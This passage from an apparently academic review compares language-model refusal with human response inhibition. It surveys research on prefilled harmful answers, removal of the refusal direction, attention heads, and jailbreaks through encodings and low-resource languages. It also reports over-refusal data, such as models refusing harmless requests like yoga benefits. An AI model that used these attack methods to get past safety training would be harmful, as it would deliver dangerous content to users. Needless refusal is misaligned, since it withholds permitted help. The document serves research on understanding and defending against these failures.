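The result also fits poorly with the selection view, because a character who has just refused at some length should be more likely to refuse again than one who has said nothing yet. The selection view could still explain the result if the latest words count for much more than earlier ones as evidence of who is speaking.

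These tests differ from an ordinary failure to stop because the researchers wrote part of the model's answer. When the researchers wrote none of it, the chat models that Qi and colleagues tested gave harmful answers to at most about 2% of plain requests.

The other two rows show that recovery training worked best in the situation it had covered. Training on harmful openings helped less when the harmful text came in the middle of a refusal. For Gemma-2-9B-it, training on harmful text inside refusals also helped less against harmful openings, with an attack success rate of 13.8 to 29.2%, compared with 7.1 to 22.6% after training on openings. Both kinds of training used 50 harmful tokens, and both usually worked less well when the test used 75 or 100. The models seem to have learned to stop in particular circumstances rather than in general.

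### Stopping deep into an answer

Newer models have the same weakness. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) began models' responses with up to 2,500 tokens of harmful answers from a deliberately misaligned GPT model, then searched the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases. On one set of requests, 25 harmful tokens cut the refusal rate from nearly 100% to below 10% in several open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly but was below 25% after 100 tokens. These rates may be somewhat too low because the search misses answers that turn harmless without an explicit refusal.

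Recovery training again helped only partly. After 500 harmful tokens, the original Gemma-2-9B-it refused at most 1.3% of requests in any of four test sets. A version with recovery training refused 47 to 61%.

Zhang and colleagues' method, Any-Depth Alignment, leaves the model unchanged. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the software copies the text so far and adds the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn to the end of the copy. The model then continues the copy for up to 20 tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software ends the answer there. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the answer continues. With this method, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens.

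A second version reads the model's internal activity at the marker instead of prompting it to write. A simple classifier, trained on harmful and harmless conversations, determines from this activity whether to stop the answer. It stopped nearly all harmful answers at every length up to 2,500 tokens and rarely interrupted harmless ones. The activity at the marker separated harmful from harmless conversations more clearly as the answers got longer. The activity at the last word of the answer was much less informative.

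In the stop-signal task, people are less likely to stop when the signal comes later. In these models, the evidence of harm grew as the answer got longer, but the refusal rate fell almost to zero. This looks more like a stop process that never started, as when a person fails to notice the signal, than one that started but finished too late. The marker probably helps because it recreates the start of an answer, where safety training has taught the model to refuse.

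The first version is better evidence about the model itself, because the model wrote the refusal. The second relies on a classifier, which can pick up information that doesn't affect what the model writes, so its accuracy doesn't prove that the model could have stopped.

In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse after the start of a harmful answer while randomly removing the refusal direction, a pattern of internal activity linked to refusing. This reduced attack success rates by about 95% across four model families and six kinds of attack.

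### Traces of safety training in later tokens

Any-Depth Alignment leaves open whether safety training has any effect on a harmful answer that simply continues. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI 2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues looked for such an effect by counting *base-favoured tokens*, to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the chat model does. At the start of answers, they counted about 45 for harmful requests and 30 for harmless ones. From the fifteenth token on, the counts were about 35 and 25.

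Bach and colleagues take these tokens as a sign that safety training is incomplete, but the counts are hard to interpret. Each model's probabilities add up to one, so any difference between two models produces some base-favoured tokens. The most frequent were line breaks, brackets and the marker that ends a text, none of which is harmful. The researchers also compared a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 chat model, so some of the differences may not come from post-training.

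They also intervened while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was writing, lowering the score of each base-favoured token in proportion to the gap between the two models. When the answer already contained four harmful tokens, this reduced the attack success rate from 47.5% to 0.2%. Most scores on tests of general ability changed by less than two percentage points.

In the formula, the gap between the trained model and the base model is the bonus that training added. The intervention roughly multiplies that bonus, so it can help only if there is one. So the trained model probably still had some preference for stopping when it was four tokens into a harmful answer, but the preference was too weak to prevail. The experiment does not show whether any of that preference remains after 100 tokens.

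Bach and colleagues then used the same idea in training, so that the base model no longer had to run alongside the chat model. They tested the results with longer harmful openings.

| Model | Attack success before (%) | Attack success after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.1 | 16.4 |

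As Qwen3-8B improved, the number of its answers that were both safe and contained explicit reasoning about safety rose from 9 to 196 out of 384. Before the training, most answers with such reasoning were still harmful.

### Deciding during the reasoning

People in the stop-signal task stop more often if they respond more slowly. A reasoning model also delays its answer, which could give it more opportunity to refuse before any harmful text appears.

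Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested whether refusal in four open models is determined before or during reasoning. For each of 2,446 requests, a model generated five chains of reasoning and then five answers from each chain. Another model scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. If the reasoning had no influence, scores for answers from the same chain would vary as much as scores for answers from different chains.

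Responses varied much less once the chain of thought was fixed. The average standard deviation fell from 0.21 to 0.11 and from 0.23 to 0.12 in two models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B it fell from 0.045 to 0.003, so the finished reasoning almost completely determined whether that model refused.

To find out when the decision formed, Yamaguchi and colleagues chose the 32 requests per model for which the reasoning mattered most. They kept the first sentence of a reasoning chain, then the first two, and so on, and let the model write the rest ten times from each point. In one of the DeepSeek models, the first sentence often settled the outcome. For a request about identity theft, the average compliance score was 0.98 when the first sentence was phrased as the writer's own attempt to work out how someone might do it, and 0.00 when it described someone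 else asking for the information. The same two sentences gave scores of 1.00 and 0.13 in the other DeepSeek model.

So in these models, reasoning moved the dependence on opening words from the start of the answer to the start of the reasoning. The two sentences also fit the selection view well. Both mention the same crime, but the first could come from anyone with a question, while the second sounds like an assistant that has received a request.

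In GPT-OSS-20B the decision formed more gradually. OpenAI trained this model with deliberative alignment, whereas the developers of the DeepSeek models report no safety training beyond the imitation. The difference in training may explain the result, but GPT-OSS-20B is also larger, and the comparison covers only requests on which the models wavered.

Reasoning delays an answer, but it can also produce arguments for complying. A slower key press, by contrast, gives the stop process extra time without helping the go process.

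### Token position and elapsed time

The prediction about started answers holds for models from 2023 to 2025. When someone supplies the first few dozen tokens of a harmful answer, models that reliably refuse a plain request usually continue it. To that extent, token position resembles the delay before a stop signal.

Unlike people, the models had no point after which a response could not be reversed. People can stop until very late in a movement, but they can't take back a key press. In the models, a short piece of harmful text could undo a long refusal, and a marker could bring back a refusal after 500 tokens of harmful text. Going and stopping also share one set of probabilities in a language model, so whatever makes continuing more probable makes refusing less probable. The race model assumes that the two processes run separately.

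Position matters mainly because a longer harmful opening usually makes the base model more likely to continue and takes the chat model further from the contexts in which it learned to refuse. To separate these two effects, researchers could supply openings of equal length that differ in how strongly the base model favours continuing, then measure the log-odds of breaking off in both models. If the chat model's log-odds stay the same number of nats above the base model's while its refusals fail, the opening is overpowering the training, much as a strong habit overpowers an instruction. If that difference shrinks towards zero, there is little inhibition to overpower, and there is less for the comparison with human stopping to explain.

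## What happens inside a model when it refuses

When a model refuses a harmful request, the refusal has become more probable than a compliant answer. Safety fine-tuning could cause this by suppressing the compliant answer or by strengthening the refusal. Only suppression is inhibition in the strict sense, and it is hard to tell from a model's output which of the two happened. Psychologists have the same difficulty with people, and some doubt that inhibition explains much.

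### Whether people inhibit responses

Colin MacLeod, who reviewed half a century of work on the Stroop effect, later argued against inhibition as an explanation. He and his colleagues accept that nerve cells inhibit one another, but they see no reason to infer that one thought inhibits another (MacLeod, Dodd et al., 2003, *In Opposition to Inhibition*). They also find much of the evidence circular, because psychologists call a slowdown inhibition and then cite the slowdown as proof of inhibition.

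An alternative to the inhibition account uses only memory and choice. Suppose someone names the ink colour of the word RED printed in blue, and then of GREEN printed in red. People are slower to say "red" for the second word if they have just ignored the word RED. The usual explanation is that ignoring RED suppressed the response "red", and the suppression had not worn off. The alternative is that the red ink brings back a memory of the previous trial, where "red" was the wrong answer, and resolving the conflict takes time.

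MacLeod and colleagues also cite work by Larry Jacoby and others on why older people fall back on habits more often. Jacoby attributes this to failing to recall what they should do instead, not to failing to suppress the habit. Refusals could fail in the same way. Any-Depth Alignment brought refusals back by recreating the start of an answer, without weakening the harmful text.

If inhibition were a single ability, people who do well on one test of it should do well on the others. Naomi Friedman and Akira Miyake reported in 2004 that holding back a dominant response and ignoring distractors were closely related, but that neither was related to resisting interference from earlier learning. In 2018, Alodie Rey-Mermet and colleagues gave younger and older adults eleven tasks, including Stroop and stop-signal tasks. Scores on each task were reliable but correlated only weakly across tasks, and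 a model with two kinds of inhibition explained little of the variation. *Age-related change in inhibitory processes when controlling working memory capacity* notes that some researchers therefore treat inhibition as a family of separate processes.

Wessel and Anderson, in *Neural mechanisms of domain-general inhibitory control*, argue instead for a general mechanism that regulates both actions and memories. Weak correlations do not refute this view, since people could all have this mechanism without differing much in how well it works.

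In *A unified framework for inhibitory control*, Munakata and colleagues (2011) propose that the prefrontal cortex keeps goals active, which inhibits the rest of the brain in two ways. *Directed global inhibition* stops all processing in a region. *Competitive inhibition* is indirect, because support for one response lets it outcompete the others. *Development of directed global inhibition, competitive inhibition and behavioural inhibition* illustrates the first with a child who obeys "Don't touch!" and the second with an office worker who has to pull the one door in the building that opens the other way. There is some evidence that the two are distinct. According to *Dynamic Neural Deactivation Bridges Direct and Competitive Inhibition Processes*, damage to prefrontal regions can impair direct inhibition while largely sparing competitive inhibition.

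### Pushing one answer down or another up

If the model can only refuse or comply, the formula for reward training cannot distinguish these cases, because adding 6 nats to the refusal gives the same odds as taking 6 nats away from compliance. The two changes give different probabilities when the model could also do something else, such as change the subject. The table shows an invented example.

| | Complies | Refuses | Does something else |
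|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 90% | 1% | 9% |
| Refusal raised by 6 nats | 18% | 80% | 2% |
| Compliance lowered by 6 nats | 2% | 10% | 88% |

The chat models that Qi and colleagues tested nearly always refused in the same few words, so their training must have greatly raised those words' scores, whatever else it did. If training had only pushed compliance down, the models would rarely have complied, but they would rarely have refused either. Wang's patching experiment points the same way, since lowering the familiar word's score did not help when the correct word lost its support too.

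OpenAI's safe completions may be closer to suppression, because that training singles out the answer to avoid more than the answer to give.

### The refusal direction

Researchers have to look at a model's internal activity to find out what happens before the first word of a refusal. For each token, the model keeps a list of thousands of numbers, which its layers update in turn. A *direction* is a pattern of change in this list, with some numbers going up and others going down in fixed proportions.

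Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, searched for a direction that controls refusal.

1. They ran a model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activity after each instruction, just before the answer.
2. They averaged the activity for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

   direction = average activity on harmful instructions − average activity on harmless instructions

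3. They repeated this at every layer and at several token positions. From these candidates they chose the direction that best controlled refusal on further instructions while changing other behaviour least.

The subtraction cancels what the two groups have in common, such as being short instructions in English. What remains can reflect the harm in the request, the model's upcoming refusal, or any other difference between the groups.

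Without any intervention, 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the part of their internal activity that lay along the refusal direction made the models largely stop refusing and give harmful answers. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that such information could be dangerous.

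Removing the direction did little other damage. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on a broad test of knowledge, down from 79.9%, but scores on a test of truthfulness fell by 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points in the largest model of each family.

The model answers once the refusal direction is removed, which looks like inhibition under an 1883 definition quoted by MacLeod and colleagues. The physiologist Thomas Lauder Brunton wrote that an inhibited function "can be manifested as soon as the restraining power is removed". But competition predicts the same result, because weakening the refusal would also let a rival answer become the stronger response. Removing the direction therefore shows that it controls refusal, but not how it does so.

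The yoga answer is more informative because suppressing the ordinary answer would not by itself produce the claim that yoga is dangerous. The added direction seems to have introduced a judgement of harm along with the refusal, although models have partly separate representations of the two. However, a refusal may just have been the chat model's next most probable response after the ordinary one.

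Some models could still decline with the direction removed. Llama-2's standard system prompt, a text that precedes the conversation, includes an instruction to avoid harmful content. On another test set, the altered Llama-2 70B gave harmful answers to 4.4% of the requests with this prompt and 62.9% without it. The altered Qwen models gave harmful answers to 75 to 84% of the requests with or without their system prompt, which contains no such guidance. Arditi and colleagues suggest that removing the direction disables the trained refusal but not the ability to follow instructions. If so, a model can decline by obeying a written rule without relying much on this direction.

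### Several directions that act as one control

Models refuse requests for many reasons besides harm. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These kinds included refusals of hate speech, help with crimes, incomplete questions and questions that treat the model as human.

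The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. The directions for refusing hate speech and refusing help with crimes had a similarity of 0.92, so they are nearly the same. A general safety direction and the direction for incomplete questions had a similarity of only 0.13. The direction for needless refusals of harmless requests was almost at right angles to the one for incomplete questions, with a similarity of −0.06.

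Yet pushing a model's activity along any of the directions had much the same effect. The test set was designed so that the unaltered model refused half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. As the push got stronger, the models refused more of both. A strong push along the direction for questions that treat the model as human led Gemma to refuse 100% of the harmful requests and 97% of the harmless ones.

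The direction did affect the wording of the refusal. It led the model to stress that it was not human, while the direction for incomplete questions produced brief expressions of confusion. These differences make more sense if each direction supports a particular kind of refusal, because suppressing compliance would not explain them.

Removing a direction was less reliable than adding one. In Gemma, removing some of the directions for refusals unrelated to harm left about 30 to 50% of refusals in place. In Llama, many refusals remained after the safety direction was removed, which Joad and colleagues attribute to redundant paths.

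Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found direct evidence of such redundancy. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. When they removed 110 features together from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model complied with 70% of 861 harmful requests, even though 77 of those features had not been active on the requests. When they removed only the other features, the model complied with 43%. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B-it, the same change reduced compliance from 33% to 12%. Removing some features must have activated others that served the same function.

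Most of the features related to programming or punctuation, so it is unclear what they contribute to a refusal. But a refusal with dormant backups is not much like a single brake on a habit. Because of the backups, a failed attempt to remove a refusal also doesn't prove that the removed features were unimportant.

### Continuation heads and safety heads

The refusal direction describes the combined activity of many components, so it can hide a conflict between them. Each layer of a model contains several *attention heads*, which bring in information from earlier tokens. For example, a head might carry information from a person's name to a later pronoun that refers to that person. The layer's MLP then processes each token separately.

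In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads with opposing effects on a jailbreak that exploits a model's tendency to continue text. They used a form of activation patching to compare prompts that Llama-2-7B-Chat refused with jailbreak versions of the same prompts, and found that only a few heads mattered much. They then switched off the ten most influential heads one at a time. They called a head a *safety head* if attack success rose without it, and a *continuation head* if attack success fell.

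As a check, they made selected heads five times as strong. The table gives attack success rates in percent on three sets of harmful requests.

| Test set | Unaltered model | Three safety heads amplified | One continuation head amplified | Three continuation heads amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0 | 4.4 | 53.9 | 64.2 |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0 | 16.0 | 53.0 | 63.0 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0 | 16.0 | 88.0 | 92.0 |

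A single continuation head more than tripled attack success on AdvBench. A method that favours the safety heads over the continuation heads whenever the model picks a token reduced attack success on MaliciousInstruct from 58% to 10%. The same method with randomly chosen heads reduced it only to 53%, so the effect depends on these particular heads.

This is the clearest evidence so far that two tendencies compete inside a model. But "continuation heads" get their name from their effect on attack success, and that effect doesn't show that they carry a tendency learned in pretraining. To show that, researchers would have to test whether the same heads also help the base model continue ordinary text.

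The safety heads don't necessarily suppress anything, either. Deng and colleagues required models to answer harmful requests with an acceptance and harmless ones with a refusal. Llama correctly identified 89.0% of the harmful requests, but only 51.5% with its safety heads switched off. In this model, the heads mainly help to recognise harm, as a person has to notice a stop signal before obeying it. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they mainly produce the refusal itself. Switching them off made no difference, and amplifying them fivefold reduced the score from 97.1% to 44.6%, apparently because the model refused when it should have accepted.

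Deng and colleagues studied one kind of jailbreak in two older 7-billion-parameter models. They cut off every answer after 32 tokens, so their results concern how answers begin. A model that started to comply and then broke off would have counted as a failure.

### Refusals in base models

In 2024, researchers gave 100 harmful requests, formatted as conversations with an assistant, to the base versions of Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and LLaMA 1 7B. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and their chat versions refused 90%.

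The researchers computed a refusal direction in each base model and in its chat version. Adding either direction led the base models to refuse more than 88% of the requests. In Gemma and Qwen, removing the direction from the base model eliminated nearly all of its refusals. Safety training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that these two base models already had.

However, Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 came out after ChatGPT, so they may have learned to refuse from copies of its answers in their training text. LLaMA 1 learned from older text and still refused about half of the requests, but its refusals were often claims that it did not understand or could not help, while its chat version gave long moral explanations. Removing the direction also had little effect on the LLaMA base model, so safety training probably changed LLaMA more.

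An informal test of another base model, Pythia 12B, is even more suggestive. It refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers as user and assistant. When the prompt also described the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite, it refused all of them, though many of these refusals were claims of incompetence. The description changed who seemed to be speaking, but the model wasn't trained between the two tests, so it can't have learned to suppress anything.

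### The case for selection

Pythia's result is what we would expect under the persona selection model, in which post-training selects a character. Marks and colleagues support this view with both behavioural and internal evidence. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model's activations usually still work on its post-trained version, so post-training appears to leave most of the model's concepts in place.

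Researchers have also described an "Assistant axis", a direction in a model's activations that tracks how much the current speaker resembles an AI assistant. The Assistant lies at one end, near helpful professionals. Pushing a model towards the other end can make it stop identifying itself as an AI, and emotional conversations can also move it that way. In the corresponding base models, the axis seems to represent helpful human characters.

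Another example comes from a version of GPT-4o that became broadly malicious after narrow training. A feature that controlled this behaviour was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, so the narrow training had evidently strengthened a character type the model had already learned.

None of this evidence concerns refusal directly. If refusing depends on the character the model is playing, removing the refusal direction should change that character in other ways too. Arditi and colleagues found little change in scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics, but those tests measure ability rather than character.

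Competition better fits one case that Marks and colleagues themselves discuss. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, began its answer with "No", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suspect that the model failed to reconcile two expectations, that the Assistant is knowledgeable and that it tends to answer "No" to simple arithmetic questions. A simpler explanation is that a habit briefly overrode what the model had just worked out.

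### How training methods differ

If post-training only strengthened a refusal mechanism from pretraining, different training methods should all strengthen the same one. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) tested this on the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. They trained each model in three ways: by imitating good answers, by imitating answers that included reasoning about safety, and by preference training with ORPO. Unlike the training in the formula, ORPO has no penalty for moving away from a reference model.

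The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer to harmful requests, most of them disguised, and how often it refused harmless requests that looked harmful.

| Model and measure (%) | Base model | Imitation | Imitation with reasoning | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: harmful answers | 65.5 | 34.3 | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Llama: needless refusals | 6.0 | 59.6 | 42.8 | 34.4 |
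| Gemma: harmful answers | 72.1 | 31.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemma: needless refusals | 0.4 | 36.0 | 0.8 | 31.6 |
| Qwen: harmful answers | 33.3 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Qwen: needless refusals | 17.2 | 62.4 | 24.0 | 32.0 |

After plain imitation, Llama refused most of the harmless requests and still gave harmful answers to a third of the harmful ones, so its problem was more than a weak tendency to refuse. Reasoning cut Gemma's harmful answers to 7.9% with almost no needless refusals, so the model must have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

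In all three models, each training method produced a refusal direction different from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. The directions from plain imitation and preference training were more similar to each other than to the one from training with reasoning. The components involved also differed. In Llama, one attention head near the end of the network counteracted refusal after all three kinds of training, most strongly after plain imitation. In Gemma, many components contributed evenly to refusal after imitation and preference training, while in Qwen most of the contribution came from the MLPs.

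These results count against the simplest version of selection, in which training only strengthens an existing mechanism. They do not contradict the earlier experiments on Gemma 2 9B, where the chat version's direction also worked in the base model, because a direction can shift considerably and still control the same behaviour. Training may also be able to select the same character through different internal mechanisms.

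The comparison between methods has limits. Preference training used about 11,000 prompts, while the other methods used 20,000. When the researchers repeated a run of one Gemma model, it switched from refusing to complying on 7% of the harmless prompts. They also left out reinforcement learning on a model's own answers, which companies such as OpenAI use in safety training.

### A measurement that could separate the accounts

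Competition currently explains the most. It accounts for the stock refusals, the different styles of refusal and the heads with opposite effects. Selection better explains why base models refuse at all and why a description of the speaker can make them refuse more. Direct suppression has the least evidence, but few experiments could have detected it, because most recorded only whether a model refused.

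A better test would also record the probability of a neutral continuation, one that neither answers nor refuses, such as a remark about the request's wording. The requests would be equally harmful but differ in cue strength. Researchers would compare a base model with its chat version, and the chat version with and without its refusal direction. They would also give the base model a description of the Assistant, as in the Pythia test.

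| Account | Compliance relative to neutral text after safety training | Refusal relative to neutral text after safety training | Base model with a description of the Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct suppression | Falls | Stays the same | Complies more than the chat version |
| Support for refusal | Stays the same | Rises | Refuses less than the chat version |
| Selection of a character | Depends on the character | Depends on the character | Behaves like the chat version |

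The answer could well be a mixture, and measuring in nats would show how much each part contributes. Researchers would need several neutral continuations, in case training had changed the probability of any one of them. They would also need to keep reasoning length constant, because the refusal signal can weaken as reasoning gets longer.

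## Requests in unfamiliar languages and encodings

Safety-trained models have often complied with harmful requests written in rare languages or in encodings that rewrite text in other symbols. This is hard to explain if refusals fail only because familiar text cues a strong habit of answering. A base model's training data contains few questions and answers in these forms, so the habit should be weak there and refusals should hold up well.

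### Two causes of failure

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why jailbreaks work. With *competing objectives*, safety training conflicts with what the model learned in pretraining and instruction training, and the model follows the latter. With *mismatched generalisation*, the model learned in pretraining to understand a kind of input that its safety training never covered, so it answers without regard to safety.

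In the formula for reward training, the bonus for refusing is present under competing objectives but outweighed by the preference for complying, while under mismatched generalisation the bonus is missing. For the weakest cue in the invented example, the chance of refusal is 98% with the bonus and 12% without it, so without the bonus even a weak habit usually produces a harmful answer. Only competing objectives involve a failure of inhibition, because under mismatched generalisation nothing inhibits the harmful answer. Even with competing objectives, the competitor may be the trained tendency to follow instructions rather than a pretrained habit.

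Wei and colleagues tested three models from early 2023 on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests, and labelled the answers by hand. The table gives results in percent for plain requests and for the same requests in a text encoding.

| Model | Plain requests answered | Encoded requests answered | Encoded requests refused | Encoded requests with unclear result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
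| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3 | 3 | 6 | 91 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 34 | 66 | 0 |
| Claude v1.3 | 0 | 38 | 56 | 6 |

GPT-3.5 gave few harmful answers mainly because it couldn't read the encoding. GPT-4 could read it, but its safety training did not reliably carry over to encoded requests. Wei and colleagues therefore argue that making models larger will not solve the problem by itself, and that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

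However, this test also changed the form of the answer. When only the request was encoded, GPT-4 answered 9% of the requests and Claude answered none, so unfamiliar input explains only part of the effect. The researchers also couldn't check which inputs safety training had covered, because they had no access to the companies' training data.

### Failing to register the stop signal

Psychologists make a similar distinction in the stop-signal task, where a person may press the key despite the stop signal because the stop process finished too late or because it never started. Matzke, Love and Heathcote (2016), in *A Bayesian approach for estimating the probability of trigger failures*, call the second case a *trigger failure*, which happens when someone misses or misinterprets the signal.

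The table shows how often the invented person from the race-model example responds despite the signal.

| Signal delay (ms) | Stopping takes 220 ms | Stopping takes 270 ms | Stopping takes 220 ms but fails to start 15% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 1% | 15% |
| 150 | 10% | 21% | 23% |
| 250 | 38% | 58% | 47% |
| 350 | 76% | 88% | 79% |

At a delay of 150 milliseconds, slow stopping and trigger failures cause about the same number of errors. At the shortest delays, trigger failures cause more, because even a slow stop process finishes in time, while one that never starts still fails. With slow stopping, only fast responses are not stopped in time, and they take 363 milliseconds on average at the 150-millisecond delay. Trigger failures let slow responses through as well, which raises the average to 437 milliseconds.

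Researchers rarely have enough trials at short delays to measure the lowest error rate directly. Matzke and colleagues instead fit a model to all the response times, in which

chance of responding = p + (1 − p) × chance that going beats stopping

where p is the probability of a trigger failure. Researchers who leave out p overestimate how long stopping takes.

People with schizophrenia had seemed slow to stop, but *Failures of cognitive control or attention?* traced the difference partly to trigger failures, in which the stop process never starts, and partly to the process starting later. Both suggest a problem with attention rather than with inhibition itself. Healthy people have trigger failures too, though estimates vary widely. In *Reliability of triggering the stop process*, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 45% across participants, while *Failing to attend versus failing to stop* found a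 rate of about 1% in a different version of the task.

### Refusals across languages

A *low-resource* language has little text available for training. Researchers often define this as less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages.

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) showed that translating harmful requests into low-resource languages was enough to get harmful answers from GPT-4, but left open why it worked. Later commercial models did much better. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 on single translated requests in four such languages. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, and its highest rate was 17.4%. They contrast this with the 83% that other researchers had reported for GPT-3.5 in one of the languages. They used only 47 requests,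 so they could have missed a moderate gap between languages.

Smaller open models still have a large gap in refusal rates between languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three of these models in 23 languages. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
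|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5 | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 28.8 |
| Average | 87.9 | 43.9 |

In languages between these two groups, the average was 78.9%. The models refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so they still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones to some extent.

Other measurements from 2026 differ on how much safeguards weaken outside English. *LSR* (2026) found refusal rates of about 90% in English and 35 to 55% in four West African languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which relied on human judgements, found that safeguards were only slightly weaker in other languages than in English. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97.4% of harmful requests in each of nine language combinations, but the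 languages were widely used.

The scoring method also affects the size of the gap. *AfriGuard* (2026) measured higher refusal rates in African languages with its own automated judge than with an existing one, possibly because its judge could read longer answers. In *IndicSafe* (2026), models including Claude Sonnet 4 gave fewer safe answers in low-resource South Asian languages. In some of those languages, the models also gave more refusals and ambiguous answers, so fewer safe answers did not simply mean more compliance.

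### Separate signals for harm and refusal

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognize the harm, and recognizing it has to make a refusal more likely. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found separate internal signals for these two steps in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

When a model accepted a harmful request, its recorded activity at the last token of the request resembled its activity for harmful requests it refused. At the last token before the answer, after the formatting markers that follow a request, its activity instead resembled that for harmless requests it accepted. The earlier activity therefore tracks whether the request is harmful, and the later activity tracks whether the model is about to refuse.

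Zhao and colleagues computed a *harmfulness direction* from the earlier activity, using the same kind of subtraction that gives the refusal direction. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests. To distinguish the two, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, the models normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

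The result for the harmfulness direction is more convincing. "Certainly" does not resemble the start of a refusal, so the direction must have done more than make the model refuse. However, "No" is both the correct answer for a harmless request and a refusal word, so the refusal direction may have promoted the word itself and hidden a change in the model's judgement. A reader of the researchers' online summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, questioned whether "No" counts as a refusal. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may elicit refusal words rather than a decision to decline.

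Some jailbreaks reduced the refusal signal but left the harm signal high. In Qwen2, a detector based on the harm signal caught 75% of persuasion jailbreaks, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect harmful content, caught 17.8%. But *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress both signals, so the harm signal may stay high in only some attacks.

### Sorting failures by cause

These signals can separate harmful requests that a model did not recognise as harmful from those it recognised but did not refuse. The second group includes cases where a refusal was never triggered and cases where a stronger response overrode it, and only the latter are failures of inhibition.

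| Failure | Harm signal at the end of the request | Bonus for refusing | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm not recognised | About as low as for a harmless request | Small | Trigger failure |
| Harm recognised, refusal not triggered | High | Small | Trigger failure |
| Refusal outweighed | High | About as large as for a plain harmful request | Stop process loses the race |

The bonus is the trained model's log-odds of refusing minus the base model's. The refusal signal just before the answer can't replace this measure, because that signal tracks the outcome and could be low in all three cases.

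To classify a jailbreak, researchers would first check that the model can answer a harmless request in the same language or encoding. GPT-3.5's unclear answers show why this matters. They would then compare the jailbreak's harm signal with that of a closely matched harmless request in the same language or encoding, since an unusual one may shift the signal for every request. As a second measure, they would ask the model whether the request could cause harm. Finally, they would artificially strengthen the harm signal. If refusals return, the original signal was probably too weak to trigger them.

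### What fails in low-resource languages

Aziz and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages and scored requests in all 23 languages along it. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request had more than an 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. This included several languages in which the model rarely refused. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower overall, so fewer reached the range in which models usually refuse. Adding the direction restored many refusals, though low-resource languages needed a larger addition than high-resource ones.

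In these cases the models had information about the harm, but the signal was too weak to trigger a refusal reliably. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from three open models and 18 languages, describing the refusal mechanism as "intact but untriggered". It found no sign that anything suppressed refusals once the harm signal was strong enough. In some of the lowest-resource languages, however, the harm signal itself broke down, and a classifier applied to the later layers could barely distinguish harmful from harmless requests.

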